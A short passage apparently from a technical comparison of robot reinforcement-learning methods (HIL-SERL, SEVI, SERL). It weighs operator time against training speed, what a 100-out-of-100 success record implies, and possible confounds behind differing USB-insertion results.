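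Human effort is the hardest part to compare. An operator has to attend to HIL-SERL for roughly the full two hours of training, whereas SEVI's operators recorded 200 recoveries in advance. If operator time is expensive, a method that trains more slowly but needs less of it may cost less overall.

A trained policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials probably has a true success rate of at least 97%, but this result doesn't show how often a new training run would produce an equally good policy. The two USB results are a reason for some caution. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on its USB task in 2.5 hours, while SERL's pipeline, used without live corrections in another laboratory, reached 71% in three hours. The corrections may explain the difference, but so may the cable, the cameras or the rules about what the robot was allowed to touch.
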